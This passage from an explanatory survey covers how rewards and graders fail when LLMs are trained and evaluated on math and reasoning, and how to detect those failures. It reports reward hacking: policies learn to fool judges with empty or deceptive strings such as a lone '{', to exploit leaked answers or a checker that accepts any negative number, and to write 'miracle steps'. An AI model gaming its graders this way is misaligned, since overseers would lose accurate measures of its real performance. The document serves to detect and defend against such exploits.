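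Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to RLVR because they found none of it in models that they believe were trained without RLVR. However, two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR didn't show it either. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which they trained two copies of a 7B Olmo model that differed only in the checker that supplied the reward. With the simple checker, a gap between the rewards before and after renaming appeared at about step 250 and reached about 3.5 on a scale of 10 by step 500. With the renaming check as the reward, there was almost no gap.

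This shortcut can be fixed without judging the reasoning, because the flaw is visible in the answer itself. The renaming test is also exact and automatic, but no such test can show whether a bare "4" came from a valid calculation.

### Miracle steps and rewards for reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined correct answers from a Qwen3-4B model trained on final answers alone. They sorted the flawed solutions behind those answers into six types. One type relies on numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In another, which they call a miracle step, the model suddenly writes the correct result after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

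To see whether the model could reach these answers without reasoning, the researchers made it answer immediately and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some of the answers, but the test doesn't confirm this, because informed guesses could also put the correct answer among 64 candidates.

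Stronger models also used flawed reasoning to reach some correct answers on 32 questions where the small model had done so. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through flawed reasoning. The researchers chose these questions because they invite such errors, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

Mang and colleagues then trained the small model with a different reward, in which a language model scored the whole solution against a rubric written for that problem. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% after training on final answers. Miracle steps became 71% less common. Counting only final answers, the model solved 83.9% of problems after rubric training and 57.9% after final-answer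 training. Rubric training therefore still left a gap of 21.3 points between correct answers and sound solutions.

### A judge of reasoning is also a grader

Grading the reasoning instead of the answer requires a harder judgement. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) had nine reasoning models grade solutions with valid answers but flawed reasoning. The researchers had removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. The models received six graded examples, and any score below full marks counted as noticing the flaw.

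OpenAI's o1 gave full marks to 74.8% of the flawed solutions with correct final answers, and GPT-5 to 48.4%. Newer models did better, but the best, Claude Fable 5, still gave full marks to 16.6%. The same models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. When the final answer was also wrong, they detected the error at least 97.4% of the time.

A comparison group of 195 people gave full marks to 25.5% of the flawed solutions. Their questions were easier than the models', and they also marked down about 17% of the sound solutions, so this doesn't show that people are better graders than the newest models.

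Sun and colleagues think the models often solve the problem themselves and then take a matching answer as a sign that the reasoning is sound, as Zhao and colleagues suspected of judges that accept empty responses. When the researchers replaced the internal activity for a valid final answer with that for an invalid one in four open models, many of the verdicts changed. This is good evidence that the answer influences how these models judge the reasoning.

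Some of the flaws are debatable, though. One problem asks how many trucks are in a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites invented laws such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also says that 20 is the number that, added to its double, makes 60. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and called the jargon unnecessary. The researchers count this grade as an error, but a human teacher might agree with Astra.

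Olympiad proofs are harder to grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct proofs and compared models' grades with experts' grades on a scale from 0 to 7. The test contained 48 proofs of six problems. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and all the models stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. In a closer comparison of four models, three gave grades that were 1.4 to 2.2 points too high on average, and the fourth gave grades that were 0.6 points too low.

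LLM judges can also accept a false claim because the question assumes it. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a university-level problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the supposed proofs 0, but LLM judges rewarded them. On another problem with a false claim, the judges deducted marks from models that disproved it.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that judges sometimes repeated a flawed argument word for word and approved it. With one stricter prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs. It is unclear whether they found the errors or simply rejected most proofs, because the data had no labels showing where the errors were.

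A model can also learn to exploit a grader that scores its reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the responses, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared. In another study, a policy trained on a process reward model's scores fell from 71.11% to 31.16% on GSM8K.

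## Which checks reveal the gap between score and correctness?

Most grader faults leave traces in outputs the evaluator has already stored, so the first checks don't require running the model again. The table lists seven checks, roughly from least to most effort. The last two apply only during training.

| Check | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction rate for each model | stored outputs | answers the extractor never found | answers it found but misread |
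| Second grader | stored outputs | faults that only one grader has | faults that both share |
| Empty and constant responses | a few thousand verdicts | acceptance of text with no answer | strings that nobody tried |
| Wrong reference answers | another round of grading | verdicts that ignore the reference | rejection of correct answers |
| Reading a random sample | a person's time | errors in both directions | patterns too rare for the sample |
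| Response length in training | training logs | collapse into very short responses | shortcuts inside long responses |
| Hidden checker in training | a grader that gives no reward | reward that rises without correctness | responses that fool both graders |

All seven concern whether the final answer is correct. They don't test the reasoning behind it.

### Counting answers and rescoring

Suppose an extractor finds an answer in 60% of a base model's outputs and 95% of the trained model's, and the score rises from 45% to 70%. Of the answers it found, 75% were correct before training and 74% after. The whole 25-point gain may come from the extractor finding more answers. But some of it could be a real improvement in correctness, because the base model may have left its answer unstated mainly on questions it couldn't solve. The extraction rate can't distinguish these cases, but it shows that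 someone needs to check the outputs.

Lyu recommends reporting this rate for the base model, which a developer can measure before training. In Lyu's main comparisons, format accounted for less of the gain when the extractor could read more of the base model's outputs, although this pattern depends mostly on one extractor. A low rate can have causes other than a poor extractor. Another base model in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B, nearly always hit the token limit, so a better extractor would have found little. A high rate doesn't prove the extractor is good either, as Verma's last-number fallback showed.

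Scoring the stored outputs with a second grader takes little extra compute. Lyu did this on a laptop with a fixed extractor and attributed 82% of a reported gain to format. If two graders disagree on 12% of the responses, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 12%. Agreement doesn't put an upper limit on their error rates, because both graders may misgrade the same answers.

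The second grader can also be the worse one. In a pilot with a Llama-3.1-8B pair, training moved the answers away from the places that Lyu's fixed extractor searched, and the extractor measured a loss of 19 points. Lyu left this pilot out of the main result because its extraction rates failed a check that applied to all comparisons. An evaluator should therefore calculate the extraction rate for both graders, then read some of the responses on which they disagree.

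### Submitting responses that contain no answer

Zhao and colleagues tested judges with empty responses, such as blank spaces, symbols and opening phrases. This test works on any judge and needs no human labels. An evaluator can also submit a bare claim that the answer is correct.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues gave the same response to every instruction in AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each response with another model's. This "null model" achieved a win rate of 86.5%. They designed the response to confuse the judge, so the result shows what deliberate cheating can achieve, but not how often ordinary models benefit from the judge's mistakes.

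Newer judges still need this test. The audit by Lyu and colleagues needed 6,594 verdicts per judge. In it, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the problems but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and "True" on 0.4%, and always rejected the other strings. A user who tried only "Thought process:" would have considered both judges fairly safe.

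The acceptance rate of a single string differed from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points. Even with zero acceptances on 471 problems, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, and the result doesn't show how often a grader would accept other strings.

A deliberate search finds more deceptive strings. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that searched a judge's own likely outputs and found some that were accepted more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They treat this result as an upper bound. More realistic strings, added to a response, succeeded 27.5% to 58% of the time against Llama-based judges and at most 23% against judges based on Qwen and Gemma. Before training, a developer can also measure how often the policy writes each string, since a string it never writes earns no reward.

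### Swapping the reference answers

A grader that compares answers with a reference should change its verdict when the reference changes. To test this, an evaluator can pair stored responses with wrong references and run the grader again. If it still accepts the correct responses, it is probably solving the problems itself and ignoring the reference.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges accept empty responses because they solve the question themselves. Swapping the right reference answer for a wrong one can also test this. A judge that solves the question should accept a lone colon as a response when the reference is right and reject it when the reference is wrong. If it accepts the colon in both cases, the wording of the response or prompt is a more likely cause.

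The choice of wrong reference affects how hard the test is. If the reference for an arithmetic problem becomes "Jupiter", even a poor grader will reject a numerical response. A whole number changed by one is much harder to detect. Xin used this change to find the checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000. On four-option questions, a randomly chosen letter will match the original reference a quarter of the time, so the evaluator has to exclude the original letter from the draw.

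This test detects only wrong acceptances. A grader that rejected every response would pass it perfectly.

### Reading 200 responses

To measure both kinds of error, someone has to read both accepted and rejected responses. It's more efficient to sample the two groups separately and weight each result by the group's share of all responses. Most of a simple random sample may come from a group in which the grader is nearly always right.

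Take the grader from the earlier example, which accepts 41% of 10,000 responses. A reader checks 100 randomly chosen acceptances and finds 93 correct, then checks 100 rejections and finds 3 correct. The estimated true accuracy is

0.41 × 0.93 + 0.59 × 0.03 = 0.399

Without the weights, the reader would get 96 correct out of 200, or 48%. That figure is wrong because acceptances and rejections are equally common in the sample but not in the full set.

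The standard error is

√(0.41² × 0.93 × 0.07/100 + 0.59² × 0.03 × 0.97/100) = 0.0145

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the true accuracy is probably between 37% and 43%. The weighted sample has a margin of error of 2.8 points, while a simple random sample of 200 would have a margin of 6.8. The reader would need more than 1,100 randomly chosen responses to reduce that margin to 2.8 points.

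The same sample also gives the grader's error rates, but less precisely. Correct responses that the grader accepted make up 38.1% of all responses, and correct responses that it rejected make up 1.8%, so it accepts about 96% of correct responses. It also accepts about 5% of incorrect ones. But only three of the rejected responses in the sample were correct, and the sampling error on that count alone means the false negative rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. The equivalent range for the false positive rate is about 2% to 9%.

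Rejected responses are worth reading even when a grader seems reliable. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, format or notation. The stored reference can also be wrong. In another study they cite, 16.4% of the answers that researchers had collected as wrong turned out to be correct. A reviewer should therefore check the problem as well as the reference, and shouldn't see which model wrote the response or what the grader decided.

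Lyu and colleagues audited 200 responses by hand without seeing their rule-based checker's verdicts, and agreed with the checker on 195. Weighting each group of responses by its size raises the agreement from 97.5% to 99.7%. In all five disagreements, the checker rejected a correct response that had no box.

A sample of this size easily misses rare faults, as in Zhao and colleagues' validation of judges. An evaluator can improve the odds of finding them by separately sampling groups of suspicious responses, such as very short ones or those on which two graders disagree. Each group then needs its own weight.

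### Correcting a score for known errors

With both error rates, it is possible to correct a score without reading every response. The starting point is the earlier formula for measured accuracy, m, in terms of true accuracy, a, and the grader's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect responses, t and f:

m = t·a + f·(1 − a) = f + (t − f)·a

Subtracting f and dividing by t − f gives

a = (m − f)/(t − f)

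With m = 0.41, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the result is 0.36/0.90 = 0.40, which is the true accuracy. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to LLM judges and add a confidence interval. The interval has to reflect the limited number of graded responses, n, and the limited number of labelled ones. With n₁ labelled correct responses and n₀ labelled incorrect ones, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

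[m(1 − m)/n + a²·t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − a)²·f(1 − f)/n₀] / (t − f)²

With 10,000 graded responses and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the example's margin is 3.6 points. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for limited samples. They simulated a weaker judge (t = 0.9, f = 0.3) with 200 labelled responses and 1,000 graded ones. Their 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of true accuracy. That judge's raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

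The correction isn't always worth the effort. People could instead ignore the judge and label a random sample of the test responses. Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when the correction is more precise, assuming that both approaches use the same number of human labels and that judge verdicts are unlimited. If the judge's two error rates are equal, the correction can't be more precise at any level of accuracy unless both rates are below about 15%. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so the better approach depends on the task as well as the judge.

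### When the old error rates no longer apply

The formula assumes that t and f are the same in the labelled set and the test set. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the share of correct responses differs between the two sets. In one simulation, true accuracy was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. The correction stayed accurate, while several alternative methods became biased.

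But a new model can also make different kinds of mistakes. In the earlier example, a content-free string replaced half the responses and raised the measured accuracy to 0.505. With the old error rates, the correction gives

(0.505 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.51

True accuracy is 0.20, but the interval around the corrected value runs from 0.47 to 0.54, which makes the wrong estimate look precise. With the new false positive rate of 0.394, the formula gives 0.20 again.

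A new hand audit would reveal the problem. Among 100 accepted responses from the changed model, about 59 would be the same string and 38 would be correct. About 2 of 100 rejected responses would be correct. Weighting the two rates of correct responses by the shares of accepted and rejected responses gives an estimated accuracy of 0.505 × 0.38 + 0.495 × 0.02 = 0.20, with a margin of 5 points. Auditors therefore have to measure the grader's error rates on the new model's outputs, even if the grader hasn't changed.

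Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real models and no planted strings. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of this lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
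|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates made the comparison worse than leaving the scores uncorrected, because both judges were much better at grading Qwen's responses than Gemma's. For Mistral Large, J = t − f was 0.38 on Qwen's responses and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, a small mismatch in the error rates produces a large error in the corrected score. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be useful.

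PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts with the accuracy that people measured on a labelled sample of the model's responses. It then adds part of the difference between the judge's score on the full set and its score on that sample. That part shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate depends only on the human labels. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma higher here but overestimated its lead, and one of the two intervals in the table excludes the true value.

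A similar J for both models doesn't guarantee that a correction with shared error rates is reliable either. On mathematics, Gemma led by only 0.3 points and the data were consistent with equal J, but this correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats J and the difference in J as warning signs, not as evidence that a correction is reliable. The study covers two models and a few subjects, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

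### Watching a training run

The mix of responses changes continuously during training, so a single audit soon becomes outdated. Response length is the easiest thing to track. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, when an empty pattern took over, responses became so short that the run took about 2.7 hours instead of 5.5 to 7. But a drop in length doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut, since the brevity-trained Qwen3 model cut its responses by more than half and answered about as accurately as before.

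Checking length also misses shortcuts that come with plenty of text. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained some models with a flaw they could exploit and others without one. Reasoning length and KL loss, which measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, both changed in much the same way for the two groups.

A hidden checker, such as GPT-4o in the runs by Huang and colleagues, is more informative because it doesn't contribute to the reward, so training doesn't push the policy to satisfy it. Lyu and colleagues applied a rule-based checker to 200 outputs every 10 steps and counted the responses that the judge accepted but the checker rejected. To confirm that their set-up could detect exploitation, they also built a judge that accepted every unboxed answer, which the policy began to exploit at step 150. Without a trial like this, a monitor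 that finds no exploitation could mean that there is none or that the monitor doesn't work.

The hidden checker should work differently from the grader that supplies the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used as the standard. One policy had a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. For mathematics, it makes sense to pair an LLM judge with a rule-based checker because the two tend to err in opposite directions. Open-ended writing has no equivalent checker, so people need to read some of the outputs.

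Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained without reference answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their accuracy on single attempts stayed flat or rose. Tracking results for each problem would reveal these losses.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Some shortcuts produce a solution that looks ordinary but ends in a wrong or copied answer. Wang and colleagues developed a test for these called TRACE, based on the idea that exploiting a flaw usually takes less work than solving the problem. If a model can already pass after a small part of its reasoning, the rest may not contribute to the answer.

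The test cuts a response's reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately after each cut. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and calculated the share that earned the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve that plots this share against the percentage of reasoning kept. In an invented example, the cuts come at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. A model that relies on a leaked answer might pass 90%, 95%, 100%, 100% and 100% of the time, and one that works out the answer might pass 10%, 15%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the time. The averages, which approximate the areas, are 0.97 and 0.43. The test flags a response as suspicious if its score is above the average for the model before training.

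Wang and colleagues planted several flaws. In one mathematics set-up, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and models learned to solve the problem normally and then add a minus sign. One programming checker accepted any code containing the word "else". The researchers replaced leaked answers with wrong ones and checked whether the model still succeeded, to identify which responses relied on the leak.

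The table compares TRACE with a language model that read the full reasoning and looked for signs of exploitation. The results are for Qwen2.5-3B models trained with leaked answers in their prompts. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that were exploits with the share of exploits that the method flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | TRACE, F1 | Language model reading the reasoning, F1 |
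|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | nearly 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Programming | about 0.6 | below 0.1 |

These are good results for exploits that don't show in the written reasoning, but the researchers planted the flaws and trained fairly small models. TRACE also works by cutting reasoning short, so the model has to write some. Wang and colleagues had to leave out one programming model because it had stopped writing any reasoning, and a policy that answers with a lone "{" would cause the same problem. A response can pass early without an exploit, for example because the question is easy. Because the test adds the answer tags itself at every cut, it is unlikely to detect a model that has only learned to put its answers in the right place.

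TRACE takes more compute than the other checks on stored outputs. With ten cuts and five answers at each, checking one response means generating 50 more answers. It makes sense to use TRACE on a sample, after the less demanding checks have found nothing but the reward still looks too good.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol based on the problems in the studies they surveyed. Fiedler offers a seven-point checklist for results from LLM judges, and Lyu asks for three disclosures about extractors. The table combines the items most relevant to answer format and grader errors.

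| What to report | What readers can then assess |
|---|---|
| Name, version and extraction settings of the grader, separately for training and evaluation | whether two scores are comparable |
| Extraction rate for every model, including the baseline, and the share of invalid verdicts | whether a gain could come from newly readable answers |
| Gain according to a second extractor | how much depends on where the answer appears |
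| Both error rates, with intervals, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training | whether the grader's reliability changed |
| Whether the score is raw or corrected, and which model's responses supplied the error rates | whether the correction's assumption is plausible |
| Acceptance rates for empty and deceptive responses, if a language model is the judge | whether training could exploit the judge |
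| A trusted checker's score beside the training reward, for the final and best checkpoints and several runs | whether reward and correctness moved together |
| Results with random rewards and format-only rewards, and on benchmarks newer than the model | whether the gain needed correct rewards or uncontaminated questions |

For a benchmark score that involves no training, the first three rows and a hand-read sample cover most of the risk, and only the sample takes much time. A claim that training improved reasoning also needs the remaining checks, because training can change the error rates that the score depends on.

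Fiedler adds that researchers should state which sources of random variation their confidence intervals include. An interval based only on the number of test questions leaves out the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

Publishing the outputs and verdicts lets other people run the less demanding checks. Lyu produced 264 files of model outputs but could include only eight with the paper because of file size. Lyu offers the others on request and has published a digital fingerprint of each file, so readers can confirm that they received the original.
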